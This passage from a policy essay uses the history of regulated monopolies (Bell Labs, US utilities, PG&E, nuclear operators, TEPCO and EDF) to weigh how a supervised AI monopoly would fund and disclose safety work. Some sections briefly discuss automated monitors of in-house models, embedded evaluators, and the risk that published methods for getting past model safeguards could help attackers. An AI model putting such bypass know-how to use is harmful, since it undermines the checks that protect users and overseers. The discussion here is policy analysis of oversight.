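The feared collapse of Bell Labs had not happened by 1990. AT&T's research budget grew from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, and about a tenth of the laboratory's money still went to basic science. Bell Labs scientists did work in the 1980s that later won Nobel Prizes, but many of them had joined under the monopoly, as Arthur Ashkin did in 1952. There is strong evidence that competition increased invention in telecommunications as a whole, but much weaker evidence on whether competing companies would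 have built a laboratory like Bell Labs. The evidence also concerns the end of a nearly complete monopoly, so it does not contradict the view in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) that a little market power may encourage innovation in AI.

### What AT&T held back

A monopolist has less to gain from a new product that replaces one it already sells. Suppose AT&T earned $10 million a year from an old device and could earn $12 million from a better one. It would gain only $2 million by switching, whereas a new competitor would gain the full $12 million. Economists call this the replacement effect, based on work by Kenneth Arrow. Watzinger and Schnitzer think it helps to explain why Bell produced more highly cited patents once it faced competition.

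Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, built an answering machine in 1934 that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T's managers neither patented it nor put it on sale. Recording History's *AT&T’s Response* describes the managers' fear that people would no longer feel their calls were private if anyone could easily record them. They expected customers to make fewer calls as a result.

Popular versions of the story exaggerate how far AT&T suppressed magnetic recording. The historian Mark Clark, who found Hickman's notebook in the company's archives in the 1990s, says that AT&T refused to develop the technology for consumers and discouraged others from doing so. Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* quotes him saying this, but also reports that AT&T ordered the laboratory to stop all research on magnetic storage. The sixty years in the title are how long Hickman's work stayed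 hidden. Americans could buy an answering machine from Phonemate by the early 1970s. Hickman did not invent the idea either, since an earlier magnetic recorder called the telegraphone could already answer calls, according to Smithsonian Magazine. AT&T could keep its own research secret and keep other people's machines off its lines, but it could not stop the rest of the world from working on magnetic recording.

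The story about packet switching is harder to establish. The internet relies on this technique, which cuts a message into small blocks that can travel by different routes before the receiving computer reassembles them. In the early 1960s Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, proposed a network of this kind that could survive a nuclear attack. He later recalled that AT&T's engineers insisted it could not work and that the company refused to build it.

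Baran's recollections are the main source for AT&T's reasons. AT&T was also not the only obstacle. The Air Force was willing to go ahead without the company, but Baran himself advised against it in 1965 because he thought the defence agency that would get the job lacked the skill. Four years later the Defense Department started ARPANET, a packet-switched network that ran over lines leased from AT&T. AT&T had passed up an important technology, but a customer with its own money and researchers could develop it anyway. If AT&T had held the sole legal right to do research on networks, its mistake would have done much more harm.

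### What this means for safety research

A supervisor could let an AI monopoly charge customers for safety research, much as regulators let AT&T charge for Bell Labs. The developer could then spend ten years on a hard problem, such as working out how a model reaches its decisions, without falling behind a domestic competitor. Bell Labs is good evidence that this advantage is real.

However, the transistor promised to make AT&T's own network better and cheaper. Safety research can hurt a developer's business, for instance by showing that a finished model is too dangerous to sell. Hickman's answering machine is a closer parallel, because managers kept the result secret when they thought it would hurt their main business. A supervisor that only checked the size of the safety budget would miss this kind of secrecy. It would also need the right to see unwelcome results, perhaps through embedded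 evaluators who could follow the work as it happened.

Bell's record on sharing is mixed. It published Shannon's theory voluntarily, before the 1949 lawsuit, but outsiders got cheap and easy access to its patents only when the government threatened the company or ordered it to share them. An AI monopoly might likewise publish papers that bring it credit while withholding the tools and data others would need to check them. Even compulsory sharing would do less good under an exclusive franchise, since nobody else in the country could lawfully use the results to build a frontier model. University researchers could still test the claims on smaller models, and developers abroad could use the results to make their own systems safer.

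Sharing research is also riskier in AI. A company that licensed the transistor still needed a factory and skilled engineers to make anything, and a transistor was not very dangerous by itself. An attacker might be able to use a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards the same day. Some safety methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then helped turn language models into popular commercial products. Publishing a method like that could help a competitor catch up.

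An order to release everything, as in 1956, would therefore be a mistake for AI. A supervisor could instead require the developer to publish its methods for testing models, and to share serious weaknesses only with vetted researchers and with other developers whose models have the same flaw. Somebody would have to decide which results were too dangerous to publish. The monopolist would know the most about them, but it would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger of any that embarrassed it. AT&T's executives may have been sincere about privacy when they shelved the answering machine, but their concern also protected their revenue. A supervisor without its own experts would struggle to tell the two motives apart.

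## American electric utilities: spending under price control, and safety before and after competition

For most of the twentieth century, Americans bought electricity from whichever company served their area. These utilities usually owned the power stations as well as the wires, and state commissions set their prices by the same rate-of-return method that regulators used for AT&T. But there were many utilities, so economists could compare them. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that competed to sell power at market prices, while the rest stayed under price control. Electricity is therefore better than telephones for studying how a price-controlled monopoly spends its money, and whether it takes more care than a firm with competitors.

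### Why a utility might build too much

Averch and Johnson (1962) argued in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* that a firm under this kind of price control uses too much capital, meaning long-lived assets such as power stations and cables. They had telephones and telegraphs in mind, but economists soon applied the idea to electricity.

In their model the regulator limits what the firm may earn on its capital:

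(revenue − labour cost) / capital ≤ s

Labour stands for all running costs, and s is the allowed return. The firm's cost of capital, r, is what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. If s were below r, nobody would finance the firm. Regulators can't measure r exactly, so they tend to set s somewhat above it.

Suppose r is 7% and s is 10%. A utility that builds an approved power station for $1 billion has to pay its investors $70 million a year, but it may collect $100 million from customers. Its profit rises by $30 million a year. If it spends the same $1 billion on wages, it may collect $1 billion and its profit doesn't change. (Profit here means what is left after investors have received r, so most of the $8 billion return in the earlier example of an AI monopoly would not count as profit.)

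The utility may therefore build the station even when it costs more than it saves. A new station might save $50 million a year in wages but cost $70 million a year to finance, leaving the country $20 million a year worse off. But customers would pay $100 million a year more for capital and $50 million less for labour, so the utility's owners would be $30 million a year better off.

The general result takes a little algebra. Let K be the firm's capital in dollars, L its hours of labour, w the hourly wage, and R the revenue it earns, which depends on K and L. The firm wants to make its profit, R − wL − rK, as large as possible without breaking the limit. If the limit holds it back, it chooses K and L to maximise

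R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK)

The symbol λ (lambda) measures how much the firm's profit would grow if the regulator let it collect one dollar more than the limit. It lies between 0 and 1. At the best choice, a small change in either input makes no difference to this expression, which gives two conditions:

R_K − r − λ(R_K − s) = 0

(1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0

R_K is the extra revenue from one more dollar of capital, and R_L is the extra revenue from one more hour of labour. Under the labour condition, R_L = w, so the firm hires until the last hour of labour brings in only what it costs, as any firm would. The capital condition rearranges to R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ), which is less than r, so the firm keeps adding capital even after the extra revenue no longer covers the cost.

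Let F_K and F_L be the extra electricity from one more unit of capital and of labour. Each extra unit of electricity brings in the same revenue whichever input produced it, so dividing one condition by the other gives

F_K/F_L = r/w − λ(s − r)/((1 − λ)w)

A firm that produced electricity as cheaply as possible would make this ratio equal to r/w. The regulated firm has a lower ratio, so it uses too much capital and too little labour for the amount of electricity it makes. With r at 7%, s at 10% and λ at 0.5, it chooses its inputs as though capital cost 4%.

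In the model, lowering s towards r makes the distortion worse, according to *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes from City University in London. The firm adds capital until its return falls to s, so a lower s means more capital. If s equals r exactly, the firm makes no profit whatever it does and has no reason to avoid waste. There is a best value of s above r, but according to Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of natural monopoly*, a regulator would need to know the firm's technology, costs and customers to find it. A regulator who knew all that could instead work out the right mix of capital and labour and penalise the firm for departing from it.

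Joskow notes that in the strict version of the theory, the firm uses all its capital but gets less out of its last power station than the station costs. This is milder than the popular version, in which utilities buy things they have no use for. The City University notes describe an exception called gold plating, in which the firm might prefer expensive equipment that adds nothing to output because selling more electricity would lower prices enough to reduce total revenue.

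### What the tests found

The first tests supported the theory. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, compared a cross-section of power plants and found the effect "strongly confirmed". Spann (1974), in *Rate of Return Regulation and Efficiency in Production*, used a different statistical model and reached the same conclusion about regulated utilities.

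Later results were much less consistent. William Boyes found no sign of the bias toward capital in 1976, and in 1977 David Baron and Robert Taggart found that utilities used too little capital. In 1980 Scott Atkinson and Robert Halvorsen found that utilities used too much capital compared with labour but about the right amount compared with fuel. Fuel and capital make up most of the cost of generating electricity, so by their figures the waste was probably small.

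The methods had serious problems too. One study that supported the theory compared states that regulated utilities with states that didn't, but seven of its nine unregulated plants burned natural gas in Texas, where gas was unusually cheap. McKay (1978) argued that the early tests ignored how the power industry works. A plant can also look too big ten years later because fuel prices or demand differed from what its managers reasonably expected. Joskow concluded in 2007 that the tests had not been particularly successful.

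Joskow had offered a different account of regulation in 1974. In the model, the regulator constantly adjusts prices to keep the firm's return at s. Joskow thought that actual commissions mainly wanted to avoid controversy, and that rising electricity prices upset the public, not high profits. Commissions therefore usually reviewed a utility's rate of return only when the utility asked to charge more. As long as prices stayed flat or fell, the utility could keep whatever it earned.

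During this delay between reviews, the price is fixed, so a utility that cuts its costs by $10 million keeps the savings. It therefore has good reason to be efficient and little reason to overbuild. The bias towards capital should matter only when costs keep rising and the utility needs one review after another.

Israilevich and Kowalewski (1987), in *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, tested this with data on Ohio's seven major utilities from 1965 to 1982. All seven mostly burned coal and were regulated by the same commission, which avoided some of the problems with the Texas data. From 1965 to 1968 their average costs were falling and they rarely asked for a review. After the oil shock of the mid-1970s, costs and requests for review both rose sharply. As Joskow expected, the utilities produced electricity less efficiently from 1974 to 1982 than in the nine years before. Regulation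 also slowed their adoption of better technology, which Israilevich and Kowalewski thought mattered more than its effect on the mix of inputs, the subject economists had been debating. But it slowed adoption less in the years of frequent reviews, which Joskow's account did not predict.

There is better evidence that allowed returns have been generous. If investors expect a utility to earn exactly its cost of capital, its market value should equal the value of its approved investment. Joskow reports that American electric utilities have been worth more than their approved investment for most periods. More recently, Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis compiled rate cases going back to the 1980s and found that allowed returns had fallen much less than the cost of capital. Approved investment tended to be higher where the gap between the two was wider. This supports the everyday version of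 the argument, that utilities build more when building pays better. It fits the 1962 model less well, because there a higher allowed return leads to less capital.

I think the incentive is real, but how much it distorts spending depends on how often and how well the regulator checks.

The main reform has been the price cap. Britain used one for British Telecom from 1984, and regulators in many countries later adopted versions of it for electricity networks. The regulator fixes a price for several years and lets it change by a formula:

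new price = old price × (1 + inflation − X)

Under a price cap, the firm's price may rise each year by inflation minus X, the yearly saving the regulator expects from the firm. If inflation is 3% and X is 2%, the price may rise by 1%. A firm that saves more than the formula assumes keeps the difference until the next review, and building a new power station doesn't raise the price it may charge before then. Joskow explains that a regulator who isn't sure of the firm's costs has to set the cap high enough for the firm to survive if they turn out to be high, so customers may overpay. A cap also rewards every kind of saving, including cuts to inspections that customers won't notice until something goes wrong.

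### The same incentives in an AI monopoly

No AI developer has worked under this kind of price control, but the experience of electric utilities suggests that an AI monopoly's owners would earn a return on its chips and data centres and none on the salaries of its safety staff.

If the allowed rate were 8% and investors could earn 6% elsewhere, a $5 billion data centre would earn them an extra $100 million a year. If the supervisor ordered the firm to watch models working inside the company more closely, the firm could buy chips to run automated monitors or hire people to investigate what the models had done. It would have a reason to choose the chips even if people would do the job better.

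In electricity, the harm from this bias is mostly that customers pay too much. In AI the harm could be worse, because the chips that run a monitor can also train a more capable model. A supervisor that approved a large data centre for safety work would also be approving hardware that could be used for more of the training it was worried about.

Chips also lose their value quickly. If a firm owned $100 billion worth and spread the cost over five years in its accounts, $20 billion would leave the rate base every year. The firm would have to buy $20 billion of new equipment each year to keep its return from shrinking. A power station can stay in the rate base for decades, so a utility faces much less of this pressure.

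Some American states let utilities earn a return on money they spend helping customers save energy. The supervisor could treat an AI developer's safety research the same way, as an investment that the firm recovers over several years. The firm would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety research, and someone would have to check. Utility commissions can at least compare a company's spending with what is normal in the industry, but a country with one AI developer would have no industry norms.

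Joskow's account of passive commissions also suggests that if the price of using a model of a given quality kept falling, customers would have little to complain about, and an AI supervisor could go years without examining how the monopoly spent its money.

Averch and Johnson also claimed that a regulated firm can gain by entering another regulated market at a loss, as long as the regulator adds the new investment to the same rate base. Suppose capital costs the firm 7% a year and the regulator allows it a 10% return. If it puts $1 billion into a new market and earns only $50 million a year there, it can collect another $50 million from its captive customers to reach the $100 million it is allowed. After paying $70 million for the capital, it gains $30 million a year, and it may drive out competitors with lower costs. An AI monopoly that could also sell medical or legal software might drive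 out the companies that adapt its models in the same way. A franchise that covered only the training of frontier models would avoid the problem.

### PG&E and the money for maintenance

The delay between price reviews encourages a utility to be efficient, but it also lets the utility collect money for maintenance, spend less, and keep the rest. The best-known example is Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California.

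On 9 September 2010, a 30-inch PG&E gas pipeline broke and caught fire under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. ENR's *New Report Slams PG&E in San Bruno Blast* gives the toll as eight deaths, 58 injuries and 38 homes destroyed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that PG&E had moved the line in 1956 without noticing visible defects in the pipe. It also found that the company's programme for finding weak pipes and its checks on that programme were ineffective. PG&E also took far too long to shut off the gas.

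PG&E had a warning before San Bruno, when one of its gas pipes exploded in Rancho Cordova, near Sacramento, in December 2008. The NTSB's *Pipeline Accident Report* on San Bruno found that poor quality control and a poor emergency response contributed to both accidents.

PG&E had told investigators that the San Bruno pipe was seamless. The NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, said afterwards that "even a layperson could see the patchwork of welds". Her remarks appear in *NTSB Finding of Inaccurate PG&E Recordkeeping*, a document from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates PG&E's prices and safety. PG&E's mistake mattered because the company relied on its records to decide which pipes to inspect and how much pressure they could take.

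The regulators had not caught it. *NTSB*, the trade magazine ISHN's report of the findings, says that the CPUC failed to assess PG&E's safety programme effectively, and that state and federal rules exempted older pipelines from tests required of newer ones. As with the FCC and AT&T, having only one company to watch did not help the CPUC learn what was happening inside it.

Auditors working for the CPUC reported in 2012 that from 1997 to 2010 PG&E had spent over $100 million less on its gas pipelines than its approved prices allowed for, and had earned more than its authorised return. Part of the shortfall was in capital projects, which is the opposite of what Averch and Johnson would predict. Joskow's delay explains the shortfall better, because once the CPUC had set the price, PG&E kept what it did not spend. The audit did not show that the unspent money would have paid for a test of the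 pipe that broke.

A federal jury convicted PG&E of crimes connected with San Bruno in 2016, and a judge put the company on probation. It was still on probation on 8 November 2018, when a worn, nearly hundred-year-old hook on one of its transmission towers broke and dropped a live cable. The sparks started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Investigators for the Butte County district attorney blamed inspections that had become less frequent and less thorough, which they linked to budget pressure. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter in 2020.

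PG&E retained its franchise throughout these events. It went into bankruptcy in January 2019 but kept delivering gas and electricity, because millions of people had nobody else to buy from. California could fine the company, replace its managers and put it on trial, but could not shut it down.

A background paper from the California Senate (2020) reports that the work done after San Bruno reduced the risk from gas pipelines, but that most of it was on infrastructure, and that PG&E and its regulators had focused less on how the company managed safety. One would expect this if a utility earns a return on new pipes but not on better supervision, although replacing bad pipes was also the obvious first step.

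Two disasters at one company aren't enough to show that monopolies are more dangerous than firms with competitors. That would require comparing similar plants under monopoly and under competition.

### Nuclear reactors before and after competition

American nuclear power allows a rough comparison of safety under price control and under competition. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. These companies depended on the market price of their electricity, whereas a utility under price control could usually recover its costs from customers.

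Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, while others expected them to manage the reactors better. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested these predictions by comparing sold and unsold reactors. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the unsold reactors from the change at the sold ones. If incidents fell from 5 a year to 3 at sold reactors and from 4 to 3.5 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 incidents a year. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all the reactors equally, such as a new federal rule.

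Meltdowns are too rare to be a useful measure of safety, so Hausman looked at signs of how carefully plants were run, including unplanned events that could start an accident, fires, serious enforcement actions by the federal regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors produced more electricity. In her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, she says more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

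Her explanation is that safety incidents cost the new owners money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $50 per megawatt-hour, a shutdown costs $1.2 million a day in lost sales. A utility under price control often passed the cost of replacement power on to its customers.

Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the same incentive affected how much electricity reactors produced. Operating performance rose by 10%, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. In an earlier version of the paper, they valued the extra output at about $2.5 billion a year.

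These results count against the view that protected profits make a firm careful. Utilities with guaranteed customers could have spent more on safety, but on Hausman's measures they did no better than companies that had to compete.

But several things changed at once. The new owners bought reactors from many utilities, and by 2012 the three largest companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity. A company with fifteen reactors can move its best people between plants and apply lessons from one to all the others. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from putting more reactors under one management, which is an argument for concentration. States also did not choose at random whether to open their markets.

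The study can't rule out a greater risk of catastrophe either. About 50 reactors over ten years make 500 reactor-years. If the sales had raised the yearly chance of a meltdown from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor, the expected number of meltdowns would still be only 0.05, too few for anyone to notice the increase. Hausman also observed that some ageing plants might struggle to make money in the longer run. An owner who expects to close a reactor soon has less to lose from a shutdown.

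The owner's interest in safety is also limited to protecting the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the nuclear industry, makes this point in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, American owners spent many millions of dollars on portable pumps and generators to prevent a meltdown, which would destroy a valuable reactor. They spent nothing on filters that would protect the neighbours once the reactor was lost.

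An AI company has a similar interest in avoiding failures that interrupt its service, but less interest in preventing harms that leave the service running, such as a customer using a model to attack somebody else. Reactors also all sell the same electricity, so a nuclear operator cannot win the market by starting up three months before its neighbour, as an AI company might by releasing a model first. The sales therefore exposed reactors to market prices without much of the pressure to race that worries people about AI.

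Federal safety supervision did not change either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its own inspectors at every plant, whoever owned it, and could order any reactor to shut down. Hausman therefore compared monopoly and competition under the same strict inspectorate, so we can learn little from the comparison about competition without one.

### Inspection by other operators

The industry had a second set of inspectors. After a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each reactor every couple of years and give it a confidential grade. The chief executives hear the grades in front of one another, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. The companies put up with this because a bad accident at any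 reactor could turn the public and the government against all of them.

INPO may explain much of the industry's improvement since 1979. It explains Hausman's result less well, because it inspected sold and unsold reactors alike, and her method subtracts whatever affected both groups equally. It could explain the difference between the groups only if the new owners responded more strongly to its grades, perhaps because they had more to lose from a shutdown.

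When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations began, nearly all its members were regulated monopolies with separate territories. They did not compete for customers, so a company lost nothing by telling another how it had fixed a faulty valve. AI developers do compete, and antitrust law may also discourage them from sharing as freely. But there were dozens of utilities, so each had peers at other companies who knew how to run a reactor and could tell when someone was running one badly. A single AI monopoly would have no domestic peers to inspect it, though it could invite inspectors from abroad or train its own.

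## Two nuclear monopolies and their inspectors: Tokyo Electric and Électricité de France

A monopoly has no domestic competitors to check its work, so the public has to rely on official inspectors, who are only useful if they will act against the company. In Japan, the agency that supervised Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) let it delay dealing with a tsunami risk for years before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. In France, the state-controlled company Électricité de France (EDF) runs every power reactor, but many were shut down in 2022 while EDF checked and repaired cracked pipes, supervised by a separate safety authority.

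### How a regulator comes to serve an industry

The theory of regulatory capture owes most to the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. ProMarket (2022) traces his ideas to a study of electric utilities in which he and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulation had lowered consumer prices. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but people now associate the idea with him.

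His explanation is that an industry has far more at stake than any one of its customers. In 2019 Ohio's legislature passed a law worth about $1 billion to two nuclear power stations owned by a bankrupt subsidiary of the electricity company FirstEnergy. Each household would have paid up to 85 cents a month, or about $10 a year, and hardly anyone would hire a lobbyist or even read the bill to save that much. FirstEnergy and its subsidiary had put about $60 million into a group secretly controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House. A jury convicted him in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became head of the state commission that regulated its prices. Randazzo denied the charges against him and died before his trial.

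The Ohio case shows how cheaply a company can buy a valuable law, but it isn't evidence that monopolies are especially corrupt. The two power stations sold their electricity in a competitive market and needed help because cheap gas had undercut them.

Companies mostly influence regulators without bribing them. An official who hopes to work for an industry later may avoid upsetting it, even if neither side mentions a job. A regulator that gets most of its information from a company may judge the risks as the company does. Officials who spend years working with the same managers can start to share their assumptions without noticing. Companies can also threaten regulators, for example with lawsuits or complaints to friendly politicians.

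Critics of capture theory think people apply it too freely. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to grow more sympathetic to the railways as it got older. The letter shows only that an interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that capture happened.

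Carpenter and Moss would require three kinds of evidence: a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift. Showing that a company benefited from a rule, or had a motive to influence it, isn't enough.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the rules or replace the agency. Stigler worried mostly about rules that kept competitors out. For safety, the bigger danger is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies get regulators to weaken rules or stop enforcing them.

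### One firm or several

Stigler's reasoning suggests that a monopolist could influence its regulator more easily than a group of competitors could. Suppose weaker safety rules would save an industry $100 million a year. A single firm would be willing to spend up to $100 million a year to get them. If five equal firms shared the saving, each would gain only $20 million, and each would prefer the others to pay for the lobbying. According to *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, Stigler's theory also treats competition between interest groups as the main force behind regulatory decisions. Competitors may lobby against each other, so a monopolist would face one less kind of opponent.

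Careers matter too, since an inspector who has fined the only AI laboratory has no rival laboratory to move to.

There are good arguments on the other side. A company with an exclusive franchise already has the protection from competitors that other companies lobby for. Carpenter and Moss suggest that competing companies will unite more easily behind deregulation, which lowers everyone's costs, than behind entry barriers, which help some of them and hurt others. If so, competition does less to protect the public from lax safety rules than from unfair licensing. A monopoly with one supervisor also can't switch to a more lenient regulator, as some American banks did by changing their legal form. And reporters would know which company and agency to watch.

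A monopoly probably makes regulators more likely to be captured through careers and information, but its effect on lobbying is less clear. Japan's ten regional electricity monopolies didn't compete for each other's household customers, and they lobbied together through a single federation. The government therefore had neither the rivalry of a competitive industry nor the simplicity of dealing with one firm.

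### Tokyo Electric before Fukushima

TEPCO was the largest of the ten, with 17 reactors at three sites. The government set its household prices much as American states did for their utilities.

In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric, told the Japanese government that the company had hidden cracks in a reactor component. Officials gave his name to TEPCO and asked the company to investigate itself. The public didn't find out until August 2002, when the safety agency announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection and repair records. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 reactors for checks. It kept Tokyo supplied partly by restarting old fossil-fuel power stations.

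Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. (The US Atomic Energy Commission also both regulated and promoted nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.) Ministry officials often took jobs in the industry when they retired. Toru Ishida, who had run the ministry's energy agency, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, months after leaving the government.

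Regulators also depended on the companies for technical arguments. In 1992 a working group of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a second body that oversaw the industry, was considering whether reactors should be able to survive a long loss of all power, the kind of failure that later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. The group asked the power companies to draft the explanation of why reactors did not need to.

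In July 2002, the government's earthquake research body warned that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. It put the chance of one somewhere along the trench at about 20% within 30 years. The safety agency asked TEPCO to calculate how high the resulting tsunami would be at Fukushima Daiichi, but gave way when the company objected. TEPCO finally made the calculation in 2008 and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The company had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres, and most of the reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

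Instead of building a sea wall, TEPCO's managers asked a committee of civil engineers to study the method behind the forecast, a review that would take years. The company had just made its first annual loss in 28 years, after an earthquake shut its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007. A former manager later told prosecutors that TEPCO also feared the authorities would make it close Fukushima Daiichi until the work was finished.

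TEPCO told the safety agency about the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, a tsunami of roughly that height flooded most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament heard from 1,167 people and reported in July 2012. It called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission found that regulators had lacked expertise, postponed new rules and left safety measures to the companies' discretion. It also found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The power companies' federation had lobbied against stricter requirements.

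This is better evidence of capture than Carpenter and Moss find in most cases, because the commission could show both what the companies had asked for and what they had gained. But capture doesn't explain everything, because TEPCO kept its most alarming tsunami calculation to itself for nearly three years, and even a determined regulator couldn't have acted on it without seeing it. An agency with its own tsunami experts, however, could have done the calculation in 2002.

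It is also uncertain whether stricter regulators would have prevented the disaster. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held, by three votes to one, that the state was not liable to people who had fled the area. The majority reasoned that the tsunami was much larger than the one forecast, so a sea wall based on the forecast would probably have failed. The dissenting judge thought that TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight.

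Monopoly and a weak regulator did not make the disaster inevitable. Tohoku Electric, another regional monopoly under the same regulator, owned the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the epicentre. The wave there was about 13 metres high, but the plant's builders had put it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely.

### Japan's new inspectors

In September 2012, Japan replaced the old agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is outside the economy ministry. The law restricted NRA staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power and let the NRA apply new safety standards to existing reactors. No Japanese reactor ran from September 2013 to August 2015. Nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity before the disaster, and Japan replaced most of that supply with electricity generated from expensive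 imported fuel.

But the government kept TEPCO in business because someone had to supply Tokyo, compensate victims and clean up the plant. In 2012 it put ¥1 trillion into the company and took control of it. TEPCO has had to compete for household customers since Japan opened that market in 2016.

TEPCO wanted to restart units 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the opposite coast from Fukushima. According to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*, the two reactors would add about ¥100 billion ($633 million) a year to its earnings. The NRA approved them in December 2017, but in April 2021 it banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant because of poor security, including the unauthorised use of an ID card. World Nuclear News' *Tepco to remove fuel from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7* reports that the NRA lifted the ban more than two and a half years later, only after further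 inspections showed that security had improved.

Unit 6 started up in January 2026, after nearly 14 years offline. Unit 7 has stayed shut because TEPCO missed an October 2025 deadline to finish an emergency control centre that would help contain an accident after a terrorist attack. Argus Media's *Japanese utility Tepco faces nuclear restart delay* (2025) reported that the completion date had already slipped from March 2025 to August 2029. In November 2026 TEPCO announced a further delay of more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). If each unit is worth half of the ¥100 billion, the rule costs TEPCO about ¥50 billion a year.

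The NRA has been more generous to companies that have not yet missed the deadline. They used to have five years from the approval of a reactor's construction plan, but in April 2026 the NRA proposed to count the five years from the start of commercial operation, which would give unit 6 until April 2031 instead of September 2029. A reactor could therefore run for five years without the control centre. In August the Thai news site RYT9 reported that the change would prevent a reactor at Onagawa from having to stop in December 2026.

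The change looks like capture, but the evidence is mixed. Only one of the 12 reactors with finished control centres had met the deadline, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026). The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, argued that rules nobody can meet don't work as rules. JAIF's *NRA Extends Deadline for Anti-Terrorism Facilities to Five Years* (2026), from the nuclear industry's association, adds that he refused to help reactors whose deadline had already passed, including TEPCO's unit 7. The old deadline had also forced a reactor at Sendai in southern Japan to stop in 2020, after its owner missed it. But the NRA had already moved the deadline's starting point once, in 2016. If it keeps changing the deadline when most companies are late, they will have less reason to hurry.

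A scandal at another utility, Chubu Electric, shows how much the NRA can still miss. Chubu applied to restart two reactors in 2014 and 2015 and gave the NRA manipulated earthquake data for years. The NRA began investigating after a whistleblower contacted it, and suspended its review in December 2025. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data* reports that outside investigators found no direct link between the company's leaders and the manipulation. But the leaders had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for getting the permit. In September 2026 the president and chairperson announced their resignations, and Chubu said it would withdraw its applications.

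The authorities handled this tip far better than Sugaoka's. But strict approval rules gave Chubu's staff a stronger reason to cheat, because the company could not earn anything from the reactors until the NRA approved them.

### France's shared cracks

In 2021, EDF's 56 reactors produced about 69% of France's electricity. The state owned most of the company and bought the rest in 2023. Since 2006, France's nuclear safety authority, the ASN, had been legally independent of the ministers who depended on EDF for cheap power. The ASN had about 500 staff and could call on a public research institute with about 1,700 more. France merged the ASN and the institute in 2025.

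The ASN had used its power to stop reactors before the cracks appeared. In October 2016 it ordered EDF to stop five reactors for tests, because steel parts in their steam generators might be weaker than the design required. In September 2017 it ordered EDF to shut all four reactors at Tricastin, because an earthquake could have broken the bank of a nearby canal and flooded the plant. EDF reinforced the bank before it restarted the reactors. Tricastin, like Fukushima, was at risk from an earthquake followed by a flood, but the ASN acted before either happened.

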